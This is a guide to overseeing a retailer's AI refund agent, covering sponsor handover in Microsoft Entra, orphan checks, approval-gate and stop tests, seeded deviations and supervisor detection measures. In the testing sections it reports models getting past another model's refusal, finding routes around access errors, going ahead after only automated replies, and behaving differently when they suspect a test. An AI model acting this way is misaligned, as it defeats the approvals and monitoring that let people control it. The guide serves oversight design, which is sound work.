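Suppose Brandt's last day is a Friday. Ruth Adeyemi, a senior refunds adviser, will replace Ferreira as deputy.

| Time | What happens | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | Ferreira reads the register entry and recent deviations, and accepts the job | 1 |
| 10 a.m. | Ferreira and Adeyemi pass the stop test from their own logins | 1 |
| 2 p.m. | New approval requests start going to Ferreira | 1 |
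| 3 p.m. | Six requests remain in Brandt's queue | 1 |
| 3:40 p.m. | Brandt approves refunds of $260 and $480, but a backlog delays the payments | 1 |
| 3:55 p.m. | She approves a $310 refund on her phone, which has lost its connection | 1 |
| 4 p.m. | Danso confirms the handover, and the four requests with no recorded answer move to Ferreira | 2 |
| 4:05 p.m. | The payment system rejects the $260 and $480 approvals because they carry period 1, and sends both requests to Ferreira | 2 |
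| 4:12 p.m. | Brandt's phone reconnects, and the payment system rejects the $310 approval for the same reason | 2 |
| 4:30 p.m. | Ferreira has reviewed all six requests: he approves five and holds one until the warehouse inspects the item | 2 |
| 5 p.m. | Brandt leaves, IT disables her account, and the duty manager's shift begins | 2 |

All three rejected approvals were less than 30 minutes old, so they would have passed if the time limit were the only check. Reviewing the $260 and $480 refunds again takes Ferreira about eight minutes and probably changes nothing, because Brandt had the authority to approve them and no reason to approve bad ones. The rule matters more when the retailer removes a supervisor over a conflict of interest, because her latest approvals are then most in doubt.

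Without a handover, the agent would make about 26,700 decisions without an owner between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. The duty managers would still answer its alerts, so little would look wrong at first. But nobody would correct recurring errors or check that the rota was working, and the effects would show later.

### Microsoft's lifecycle workflows

Brandt also built a small agent that drafts a weekly refund report. She is its only sponsor in Entra, and nobody remembered it on Friday. Microsoft's Lifecycle Workflows can catch agents like this. A workflow is a list of tasks that the software runs when an employee joins, moves or leaves, and Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes three that concern sponsors:

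- Notice to the manager: an email says that the employee who moved or left was a sponsor, so the manager can consider who should replace them.
- Notice to co-sponsors: an email tells an agent's other sponsors about the change.
- Transfer to the manager: the software finds the employee's manager and every agent the employee sponsors, adds the manager as a sponsor and removes the employee.

An administrator has to add each task to a workflow for people who move or leave. According to Microsoft's *Configure the arguments for built-in Lifecycle Workflows tasks*, the transfer task has no settings and requires the employee to have a manager on record. The task would therefore transfer the report agent to Danso, even if Ferreira were the better choice. If Brandt's manager field were blank, the task couldn't run as intended, and Simform found no documented fallback.

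Administrators select the notices and the transfer separately. Microsoft's sample email tells the manager "you have taken over their agent ID sponsorships", so an administrator who selected only the notice could announce a transfer that hadn't happened. The sample also doesn't name the agents. The retailer should rewrite it to list the agents or link to them, and should run the transfer before sending the notice or deleting the employee's account.

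### Whether the transfer is automatic

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager automatically or only through a configured task. *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without workflows, agents "silently transfer" to the manager and nobody receives an alert. *Manage agent identities in your organization* also describes the transfer as automatic. But Microsoft's pages about the workflows themselves list the transfer as a task that an administrator selects.

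The dates below belong to saved copies of the pages, so Microsoft may have written the text earlier.

| Copy dated | Microsoft page | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2026 | Microsoft's workshop guide | Transfer happens silently without a workflow |
| 30 April 2026 | Microsoft's page on sponsor tasks | Two notices, both in preview, and no transfer task |
| 21 May 2026 | Microsoft's page on sponsor tasks | Two notices and a transfer task |
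| 11 June 2026 | Microsoft's governance overview | Transfer to the manager is automatic |
| 3 September 2026 | Microsoft's administration guide, Azure China edition | Transfer is automatic; lists only the two notices |

A Microsoft blog post gives a third version, in which the company learns of the change and "can reassign responsibility". Outside readers disagree about how the transfer happens. Simform says it happens only through a configured task, while *Control 2.26*, part of a practitioners' framework for financial firms, treats it as a built-in default and adds a workflow on top.

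Microsoft Entra has a task for transferring sponsorship of an agent, which needs both a workflow and a manager on record. Whether Entra also transfers sponsorship without a workflow is less clear. Microsoft doesn't say what counts as leaving for the automatic transfer, and it could mean that the sponsor's account was disabled or deleted, or that someone entered a leaving date. The security company Semperis notes that deleting a sponsor's account can leave an agent with no sponsor, which is hard to reconcile with a dependable automatic transfer.

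Microsoft may have changed the behaviour when it added the task in spring 2026 and left the old wording in place. Or it may use "automatic" loosely, since its release notes apply the word to the workflow templates. The retailer should set up the task and then test what happens without it. It could create a test agent sponsored by a test employee, disable and later delete the employee's account, and check who the agent's sponsor is after each step.

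### Who should take over

Transferring an agent to the line manager always keeps a name in the register, but the new sponsor may not know that the agent exists. For the refund agent, the transfer would also make Danso both the supervisor and the next escalation tier, so he would pass major deviations to himself and authorise his own restarts. Entra sponsorship would let him disable the agent's identity, but not give him access to the pause button in the retailer's own console.

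Managers can also accumulate agents as their staff leave. *Troubleshooting — Control 2.26* includes procedures for when someone who sponsors many agents leaves and for reassigning sponsors in bulk after a reorganisation. Simform gives the example of a finance manager whose manager field goes blank after her department head leaves in June. When the finance manager leaves in September, a transfer that relies on that field would fail.

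| Option | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Always a name on record, if the manager field is accurate | May not know the agent, and may also be the next escalation tier |
| Deputy | Knows the agent and has passed the stop test | Leaves the deputy's job empty, and may be overloaded or leave too |
| Group | One person's departure doesn't remove everyone's access | Each member may expect another to act |
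| Suspension until someone accepts | No unsupervised decisions | Stops useful work |

Suspending the refund agent would send about 417 requests an hour to human staff. Suspending the report agent would cause much less disruption, and if nobody asks for the missing report, the retailer can retire that agent.

Restarting a suspended agent also needs planning. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a September revision stating that sponsors can disable an agent but can't re-enable it. The documentation had previously been inconsistent on this point. If the retailer suspended the refund agent through Entra, Ferreira would need either its technical owner, Joan Whitlock, or an administrator to turn it back on.

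The deputy is the best default supervisor for any important agent, provided an absence drill shows he can do the job alone. If there is no deputy, the line manager can hold the role briefly. The retailer might give Danso one working day to accept supervision of the report agent or find someone who will, and suspend the agent if he does neither.

### Sponsors with disabled accounts

Companies often disable a departing employee's account and delete it later. Microsoft has a sample email informing a manager that an employee left "a while ago" and that their disabled accounts will be deleted that day. Until Brandt's account was deleted, Entra would still list her as the report agent's sponsor, although she could no longer sign in.

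Semperis warns that Entra's overview page doesn't count such agents as unmanaged, because they appear to have a sponsor. Semperis says the count covers agents with neither an owner nor a sponsor, so it might omit an agent that still had an engineer as its owner, even after the sponsor's account was gone. According to Simform, Entra doesn't automatically check for disabled sponsor accounts. Semperis sells software that finds these agents, but the retailer can also look for them itself, since ordinary Entra users can view each agent's owners and sponsors.

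A nightly check could work as follows:

1. List every agent and its sponsors.
2. Replace each group with its members.
3. Look up each person's account and staff record.
4. Count the sponsors who are still employed, have an enabled account, aren't on long leave and have accepted the job.
5. Flag every agent with a count of zero.

On the Friday night, the results might look like this.

| Agent | Sponsor on record | Active sponsors | Result |
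|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Ferreira | 1 | Supervised |
| Report agent | Brandt, whose account is disabled | 0 | Orphaned |
| Invoice agent | A group of three people who have all left | 0 | Orphaned |
| Survey agent | None, because IT deleted the sponsor's account | 0 | Orphaned |

An empty list of unowned agents could mean that every agent has a supervisor or that the check has failed. *Troubleshooting — Control 2.26* covers orphan scans that return empty or old results, workflows that don't start, and broken connections to staff records. The retailer could keep a harmless test agent whose sponsor's account is disabled. If that agent is missing from the list, the check isn't working.

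Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* summarises a Microsoft preview policy that notifies owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy would catch abandoned drafts, but it would miss an agent that has no owner and is still processing refunds.

Time-limited access is a better backstop. Microsoft says the sponsor gets a warning before an agent's access expires, and that the agent loses access if the sponsor does nothing. An agent whose sponsor had left would eventually stop, but the warning might go only to that sponsor, so refunds could fail without notice. A second sponsor would reduce that risk.

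In May 2026, a Microsoft employee said that periodic reviews of whether agents still had owners were manual and that more automation was planned (Microsoft, 2026). Entra Diff has since listed preview policies that can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. The retailer should check whether a disabled account counts towards that minimum. Reconfirmation can't replace the nightly check, because if it took place every 90 days, an orphaned refund agent could make 900,000 decisions before anyone noticed.

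## Testing the stops, approvals and alerts

The nightly check can show that the refund agent has an active supervisor, but not that a refund stops when she refuses it. The retailer has to test that before launch by having her refuse a refund. It should run most of these tests on a copy of the agent connected to a test payment system, because if the approval step failed on the live system, the agent would pay out real money.

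### An approval queue that failed open

The developer of the approval queue mentioned earlier built it to hold decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make. The agent could prepare an action, but only a person was meant to release it. An audit found that some scripts carried on when a component they needed was missing, and that some commands ran without the validation the gate was supposed to enforce. The system could therefore report that an approval existed even though the action had bypassed the approver.

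A control "fails open" if it lets actions through when it is broken or missing. The same developer found this fault in a second control, which was supposed to block code changes until there was a reproducible failure for them to fix. It stopped enforcing the rule when a required program was missing. Neither control gave any outward sign of the fault. Two cases from one developer don't show how common it is.

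Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective supervisor also apply to a gate. The queue's developer recommends checking these conditions against what the software does rather than against the policy document.

| Condition | What the tester does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Refuses, cancels, reduces and ignores a $900 request in turn | The payment doesn't match the decision |
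| Epistemic access | Asks the approver to find the order, the customer's message and any earlier refunds | She can't open one of them before deciding |
| Self-control | Fills the queue and watches what happens near the deadline | The screen approves by default, or she stops reading |
| Fitting intentions | Asks the approver what she is checking for | Her answer doesn't match the risk that the gate exists to catch |

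The retailer should decide before testing which results count as failures, because a team eager to launch can otherwise explain away almost any bad result.

### The test plan

| Test | Set-up | Expected result | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | A manager refuses a $900 refund | No payment by any route | The gate records decisions without controlling payments |
| Approval service off | The agent handles a $900 request and a valid $45 one | The $900 waits and the $45 goes through | The gate fails open, or one fault stops all refunds |
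| Monitor off | The tester stops the monitor for ten minutes | The agent pauses within two minutes and the supervisor on duty gets an alert | Deviations can go unseen |
| Log store off | The tester disconnects it for ten minutes | Refunds wait, then resume with complete records | The agent can pay without leaving a record |
| Expired approval | The agent presents an approval that is 31 minutes old | The payment system rejects it and creates a new request | Old decisions can release money |
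| Absent supervisor | Nobody answers a major alert | It reaches a second person, then Danso, then the chief operating officer, each on time | The path depends on one person |
| Stop mid-task | Brandt pauses the agent just before it pays | No further actions, and no double payment after the restart | A stop leaves money or customers in an unknown state |
| Reconstruction | A stranger to the case gets only the order number and the audit trail | Her account matches the tester's notes | The trail can't support an investigation |

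### Refusals

The tester should look for the $900 in the payment system's own records, because the approval queue may show "refused" even if the money was paid. The test should also cover every other function that can pay a customer, including the goodwill function. If the manager cuts the refund to $600 instead of refusing it, the payment system should release exactly $600.

The agent's reaction to a refusal also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes office tasks that begin just after a second AI model has refused an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. At its highest reasoning setting, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, where the obstacle was an access error or a software warning, Sol looked for another way to finish the task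 in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

The two tests used different tasks, so the wording of the refusal may not explain the gap. Still, the retailer's gate could return a plain message, such as "A manager refused this refund. Do not pay it by another route", and the tester could compare the results with those from an error code alone.

### Outages

Tallam proposes that an action go ahead only if every control that applies to it confirms. A $900 refund would then need the approval service, the monitor and the log store to be working, while a $45 refund within the time limit would need only the monitor and the log store.

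Switching the approval service off tests only the easy case, because the payment system gets a clear error. The tester should also try a slow response and an empty one. If the payment system only checks for the word "refused", it will pay when the answer is empty, so it should check for "approved" instead.

A broken monitor is harder to notice because a working one also sends no alerts when nothing is wrong. The retailer could have the monitor send a signal every minute and pause the agent when two signals in a row are missing. At seven decisions a minute, the agent would make about 14 unmonitored decisions before the pause, which the monitor should check once it recovers.

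Recovery needs its own test. If the log store were down for an hour, about 417 requests would be waiting when it came back. The tester should check that the agent handles each one once, and that the software doesn't drop any or pay any twice.

### Expired approvals

Each check on an approval needs a separate test. The wardrobe approval described earlier failed three checks at once, so the payment system would have rejected it even if two of those checks had been broken. The tester should start with a valid approval and confirm that it releases the money, because a system that rejected everything would pass all the other tests. The tester then violates one condition at a time, such as the 30-minute limit or the supervisor's period number, and confirms that the payment system rejects the approval each time.

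### Absent supervisors

The absence test should use the real rota and phones, and should be run at least once at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The likely faults are ordinary, such as an old phone number or a phone that silences unknown callers. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when to expect them.

A second version has Brandt acknowledge the alert and then do nothing, to check that the case still reaches Danso on time.

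In a third version, the agent asks for approval and receives only an out-of-office reply. It should keep waiting. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in OpenAI's system card, found that in simulated cybersecurity tasks Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). Those tasks were deliberately difficult and unlike refunds, but the test takes little effort to run, and the approval gate should block the action until a person approves it, whatever the agent does.

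### Stopping mid-task

To pay a refund, the agent reads the claim, checks the order, records the payment it is about to make, pays, and emails the customer. The tester should stop it after each step, because each stop leaves different work unfinished. If the agent stops after paying, the customer has her money but no email. If it stops after recording the payment but before making it, the tester should see whether staff remember to ask the bank whether it went through.

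The tester should also measure the time between Brandt pressing the stop button and the agent's last action. If it is 30 seconds, the agent makes three or four more decisions in that time.

Restricting an agent partway through a task is another kind of stop. OpenAI tested this on "dots", its always-on agents built on Astra, by changing their scope or permissions during a task. They responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which permission explicitly changed. They did less well when they had to infer the limits. In a separate test, the agent worked through a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without notice. Moderate violations rose from 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between to 19.7% with ten. The retailer should therefore state any new limit explicitly, and test the agent on a long run of refunds as well as single ones.

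### Rebuilding a case

For the reconstruction test, the retailer could choose someone from finance who has never seen the case and give her 30 minutes to answer the seven questions the audit trail was designed to answer. The tester then compares her answers with notes taken during the test.

She should write "can't tell" for any question she can't answer from the trail. One case should have a missing entry, to test whether she notices the gap or fills it with a guess. Tallam reports that evidence could be reconstructed in every trial of the design's core software. That is encouraging about the format, but the trials didn't test whether a finance employee can follow a live agent's records.

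### Recall and precision

The refund agent should also ask for approval when its policy requires it, and two measures describe how well it does so:

recall = requests for approval in cases that need it / all cases that need it

precision = requests for approval in cases that need it / all requests for approval

Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 refund decisions need approval. The agent asks for approval 120 times, and 90 of those requests are for decisions that need it.

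recall = 90 / 100 = 90%

precision = 90 / 120 = 75%

The agent tries to pay the other ten refunds without asking. Its 30 unnecessary questions take two hours of a manager's time, at four minutes each. Because the test has only 100 cases that need approval, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of cases that need approval. The agent asked unnecessarily in 30 of 9,900 cases, or 0.3%. At that rate, it would probably ask no unnecessary questions in a test with 100 cases that need approval and 100 that don't, and its precision would look almost perfect. The retailer should measure precision on an ordinary day's requests, and recall on a larger set of cases that need approval, including refunds of $201 and claims on day 31.

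*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, combines the two measures into one score:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This penalises an agent that reaches high recall by asking about everything. The refund agent would score 0.82, but so would an agent with 75% recall and 90% precision that tried to pay 25 refunds without permission. The retailer should therefore report recall and precision separately.

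*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds a measure of outcomes, the share of high-risk, irreversible actions that happen only after explicit confirmation. It treats anything below 100% as a critical failure. The refund agent could reach 100% despite its 90% recall, because a working gate would block its ten unapproved attempts before they became payments. A lower figure would mean that the gate had let an unapproved payment through.

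For many consumer agents, the user confirms actions. But the refund agent's customer wants the money, so her "yes, go ahead" can't count as approval. The test should include customers who wrongly believe that a manager has already approved the refund.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gave an early figure for how often an agent asks for approval when it should. Without safeguards, Operator, an agent that used a web browser for tasks such as shopping and email, made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. Five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, such as emailing the wrong person. OpenAI then trained it to ask before finalising actions like these, and estimated that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%. On 607 tasks in 20 risk categories, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Four months later, OpenAI (2025) reported 94%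 for a new version, and 100% for financial transactions.

OpenAI gave no precision figure alongside either result. An agent that asked before every click would have reached 100% recall and been useless.

For the Astra card, OpenAI measured harm rather than questions asked. It placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and compared the results with and without a written policy on when to ask the user.

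| Model | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy | All bad outcomes, no policy | All bad outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

These rates come from deliberately difficult tasks, so they don't predict ordinary use. The policy helped the older model much more, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, which were 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A clear policy is worth having, but an agent that still makes some unauthorised transactions also needs a gate that doesn't depend on its judgment.

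OpenAI also tested the software that reviews dots' actions. The company edited real runs by employees' agents so that one action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence in which the user permitted it. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories and measured how many the reviewer rejected. It then replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer rejected ordinary work. The reviewer was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had given permission. The retailer could run a similar test by taking a $350 refund that a manager approved, removing the approval, and checking that the payment system rejects the refund.

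### Benchmarks of asking and handing over

Clear written limits make a large difference. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models explicit rules on when to act and when to ask. Averaged over the two kinds of case, the models were right 97.3% to 100% of the time, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. They also made no mistakes at 17 decision points adapted from retail tasks. The refund agent's limits are numbers, so it should follow them well.

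Without explicit rules, models were much less consistent. Pochampally tested ten models on everyday tasks such as deleting files and sending messages. All ten asked less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when acting. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. Even so, the retailer should let the agent act with test tools and not just ask it what it would do.

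High overall agreement with human judgments can also mislead. A crude rule that looked for risky words agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did. But when Pochampally changed one important fact in a scenario, such as whether a deletion was permanent, the rule changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs. The retailer should also test with pairs like these, such as the same refund on day 30 and day 31.

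The tester also has to distinguish a request for permission from a request for information. An agent that asks "Which order do you mean?" hasn't asked whether it may pay. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) found that when nine models asked a question before a destructive action, it was usually a request for information. Claude Haiku asked for permission most often, but for only 3.8% of such actions. The benchmark's official score counts either kind of question as a failed turn, so a model can rank well by never asking.

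Whether an agent stops can depend on what its tools show. Suppose two customers are called Maria Lopez and the order search returns only one of them. The agent has no reason to ask which Maria Lopez it is dealing with, and may refund the wrong person. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) recommends varying what the tools show during tests, and labelling the results of any search that may omit matches as possibly incomplete. In its retail benchmark, agents with a search that checked the customer's street completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched, provided the customer knew the street and told the truth.

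The retailer should rerun its tests whenever it changes the model, because a new model can change all these results. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated how readily models pass a decision to a person and found a 38-percentage-point gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Neither size nor design predicted how models differed. Telling models the cost of errors and giving them more time to reason brought their choices close to the best possible, though only in yes-or-no predictions with fixed, known costs.

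How a company gives an agent its policy also affects how reliably the agent follows it. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark of customer-support agents, an agent guided by the structure of the workflow followed procedures more reliably than one with a fixed prompt.

Some customers need a person even when no payment needs approval. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a rule for scoring these handovers, which compares whether the conversation required one with whether the agent's final reply made one. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count, but promising that someone will be in touch does. The retailer should also check that the case reached a person's queue, since an agent can promise a call without arranging one.

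A triage agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) scored above 90% on both precision and recall for handovers. Automated graders agreed with people in 76% to 92% of cases on objective criteria, but in only around 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration, so people should grade the handovers that depend on a customer's distress.

### What a simulation leaves untested

Simulated customers usually answer promptly and stop when the script ends, so tests may miss what happens when a real customer writes again from another address, phones the shop while the agent waits for approval, or disputes the charge with their bank. A test payment system may have no midnight transfer, and its clock may match the log's exactly. The retailer should also run the tests at full volume, because a gate that works for one request may time out when 400 arrive together.

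The agent may also behave differently in a test. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. An agent that suspects a test might be more careful than usual, or less careful because it thinks nothing is at stake.

The retailer can close some of these gaps only by testing the live system. It could buy a $201 item from itself with a company card, ask the live agent for a refund, and have the duty manager refuse it. If the gate fails, the money goes back to the retailer's own card. Outage tests should stay on the test copy, because switching off the live approval service could let other people's refunds through without approval.

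## Testing whether supervisors catch deviations, and deciding to launch

A working approval gate stops a refund when Helen Brandt refuses it, but she still has to recognise which refunds to refuse. To test whether she does, the retailer can plant known violations, called seeded deviations, among her ordinary cases and count how many she catches.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare this kind of test with a checklist. With a checklist, an auditor checks whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had training. An empirical test measures whether overseers detect bad outputs and step in while monitoring a system for a set time. Empirical tests take more time and expertise than checklists, but checklists may miss ineffective oversight. The retailer can run an empirical test more easily than many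 organisations can, because its numerical limits give most refunds a clear right answer.

### Planting a deviation safely

Someone outside the refunds team, such as an internal auditor, should prepare the cases, which can draw on past incidents and the retailer's criteria for a major deviation. Some should be obvious, like a $900 goodwill payment, and others should require Brandt to open a photo or compare two records. Two people should label each case separately beforehand. Cases they disagree on can help clarify the policy but shouldn't be used to score Brandt.

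The auditor should also prepare harmless cases in the same way. If one planted email contains another customer's address, for example, a second should contain the customer's own. Otherwise reviewers could learn to recognise planted cases by their appearance without checking what is wrong with them.

A case placed directly in Brandt's queue tests only Brandt. If the tester makes a test copy of the agent commit the violation, the monitor has to flag it before Brandt sees it, so the test covers both. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of major deviations and Brandt recognises 95% of those she sees. Together they catch 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so at five major deviations a day the retailer would miss about five a week. The retailer needs to measure the monitor and Brandt separately to know which to improve.

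Several precautions keep a planted case from causing harm:

- The customer and order are invented.
- The case has a hidden mark that the review screen doesn't show, and the payment and email systems refuse to act on any case with that mark.
- The software removes the case before the midnight transfer, whether or not anyone caught it.
- The audit trail labels it as a test, and the totals for real deviations exclude it.
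- Planting stops when real cases exceed the reviewers' time.

Most planted cases should reach Brandt labelled minor, so that the software doesn't pause the agent automatically and she has to notice that the label is wrong. If she presses the pause button, the agent should really pause, because a button that sometimes did nothing would be a worse problem than a short delay. Paul Danso, who knows about the test, can restart the agent within a minute, which delays about seven requests.

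A planted case counts as caught if Brandt escalates it before its deadline and gives the right reason. An unopened case counts as a miss. Staff should know that planted cases exist but not which ones they are, and should see the result soon after each decision. The retailer shouldn't tie bonuses to the number of catches, because reviewers could then earn more by escalating everything.

### Planted threats at airports

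Airports already use this method on working staff. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the security officer has to spot it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this lets officers see threats more often, gives them feedback and measures their performance. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

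Officers at the airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. But these rates may overstate how well officers detect real threats. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% showed a visual fault or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, but warn that officers may look for the faults instead of the threats.

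The retailer can reduce this problem by copying a real case and changing one fact. After the test, it can ask reviewers which cases looked artificial and discard those.

Practice on known threats doesn't fully prepare people for new ones. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested officers on items from their training and on unfamiliar ones. Under normal instructions, the officers in the main analysis caught 79% of the familiar items and 58% of the unfamiliar ones. A reviewer trained on goodwill payments may similarly miss a leaked address, so the test should include kinds of deviation that the training left out.

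### Telling ability from reluctance

A supervisor can fail to report a deviation because she can't distinguish it from an ordinary case, or because she suspects a problem but hesitates to report it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating the two with signal detection theory, which measures sensitivity (how well people detect errors) and response bias (how readily they report them).

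For Brandt, the hit rate *H* is the share of major deviations that she passes up as major. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of other cases that she wrongly passes up as major. The theory combines them into two measures:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A higher d′ means Brandt distinguishes major deviations better. A higher criterion, c, means she needs more evidence before she reports one.

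False alarms are easy to count because Danso reads every case Brandt escalates. Suppose that in each of two weeks she reviews 20 planted major deviations and 200 ordinary cases that aren't major.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Major deviations passed up | 16 of 20 (*H* = 0.80) | 11 of 20 (*H* = 0.55) |
| Other cases passed up | 10 of 200 (*F* = 0.05) | 2 of 200 (*F* = 0.01) |
| d′ | 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49 | 0.126 + 2.326 = 2.45 |
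| c | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| All cases judged correctly | 94% | 95% |

Brandt missed more than twice as many major deviations in the second week, yet her overall accuracy rose slightly because she raised fewer false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, makes the same objection to accuracy scores, because a change in the score may mean that the overseer detects errors better or has only become more suspicious.

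On these figures, Brandt's ability to spot deviations barely changed, but she became much more reluctant to report them, so more training in spotting them would probably not help. Danso should ask why she hesitates. He may have complained about unnecessary pauses, or a new target may reward short queues. If her d′ had fallen instead, he should first check what her screen showed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes between the availability of relevant cues and a person's ability to notice them. Training can't help Brandt see a purchase date that her screen omits.

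Twenty planted cases are enough to suggest that c increased, but too few to establish that d′ stayed the same. By a rough calculation, the increase in c is between 0.2 and 1.2, while d′ could have risen or fallen by as much as 1.

The formula for d′ also assumes that major deviations vary no more in how suspicious they look than ordinary cases do. Sterchi and colleagues found that this assumption fails for X-ray images. When they told officers to be more cautious, the officers caught more threats and raised more false alarms, but d′ fell even though their ability apparently hadn't changed. They recommend also calculating a second measure:

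d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [z(*H*) − *s* z(*F*)]

Here *s* is the spread of the ordinary cases divided by the spread of the threats. Sterchi and colleagues recommend setting it to 0.5 for X-ray screening. With that value, Brandt's score falls from 2.10 to 1.63, so she may have lost ability as well. The right value for refund reviews is unknown, but the retailer can estimate it by having reviewers rate their confidence in each decision. Until then, Danso should consider both explanations.

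### Rare deviations

Brandt's reluctance could also come from how rarely she sees a major deviation. In the X-ray studies that Sterchi and colleagues summarise, people generally caught fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms when threats were rare, the same pattern as in Brandt's second week. Riz à Porta and colleagues likewise attribute the missed threats to officers reporting less readily. The evidence is less consistent on whether people also become worse at telling threats from harmless items. One study found that d′, a measure of this ability, was lower when threats were rare, while a few others found no significant change.

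With the better monitor described earlier, about 4% of Brandt's flags are major. Planting 20 more major flags among roughly 200 raises the share to about 12%, which may make her more willing to report. That is useful, but her score then applies only while the planting continues. A single test before launch in which half the cases were violations would probably overstate how many she catches on an ordinary day.

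Testing at the natural rate would avoid this bias but take too long. At a rate of 4%, the retailer would need nearly 1,500 cases to include 59 major deviations, which would take about 100 hours to review. A reasonable compromise is to test with a higher rate of deviations before launch and keep planting a few cases every week afterwards.

### How many cases to plant

If a supervisor misses a share *m* of major deviations, her chance of catching all *n* planted ones is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 cases, that chance is 0.95<sup>59</sup> = 4.8%. If she catches all 59, the retailer can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 5% of deviations like these.

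| Claim, at 95% confidence | Planted cases needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% | 29 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 |

Good supervisors will often fail a test that allows no misses. Someone who misses only 2% of deviations would pass a 59-case test just 30% of the time. Letting people repeat the test until they pass would weaken the result, because a supervisor with a 5% miss rate would have a 14% chance of passing within three attempts. A better option is to choose a longer test in advance, since one miss in 93 cases supports the same claim as none in 59.

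The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If all 59 are goodwill payments, Brandt may recognise the first and then catch the rest for the same reason, and the result doesn't show whether Brandt would catch leaked addresses. The result also applies only to the person tested. If three reviewers check 20 cases each and miss none, the test supports only a miss rate below 14% for each reviewer. Duty managers who work at night need their own results from night shifts.

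Planted cases also can't reveal some patterns. If the agent wrongly refuses more refunds to customers with foreign names, each refusal may look reasonable when Brandt reads it alone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that detecting unfairness requires choosing a standard for it first. The retailer would have to compare refusal rates across groups of similar claims.

Very rare failures are harder to test for. To support a claim that the agent causes some disaster less than once in a million decisions, the retailer would need about three million decisions without one. That would take 300 days at full volume, and someone would have to notice any disaster that occurred. No pre-launch test of ordinary length can support such a claim, so the retailer has to rely on limits on the agent's access to protect against these failures.

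### Shadow running and limited release

In shadow running, the agent makes decisions on copies of real requests while staff decide the originals and pay them. The retailer could do this with 1,000 requests a day for two weeks. When the agent and staff disagree, someone who doesn't know which decision came from the agent should judge the case, since staff also make mistakes. Brandt and her deputy, Luis Ferreira, can take their seeded tests in the same two weeks, with no customer's money at stake.

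At the assumed rate of one major deviation in 2,000 decisions, these 14,000 decisions would contain about seven. A sample this size would reveal a common fault but measure the rate poorly, because seven deviations would be consistent with anywhere from two to ten a day at full volume. Shadow running also can't show how customers respond to the agent, because they never receive its messages.

The next step is a limited release. The agent might handle 500 real requests a day for four weeks, pay no more than $50 and work only when Brandt or Ferreira is on duty. Every payment should go through the ordinary refund function, so staff can cancel it until midnight.

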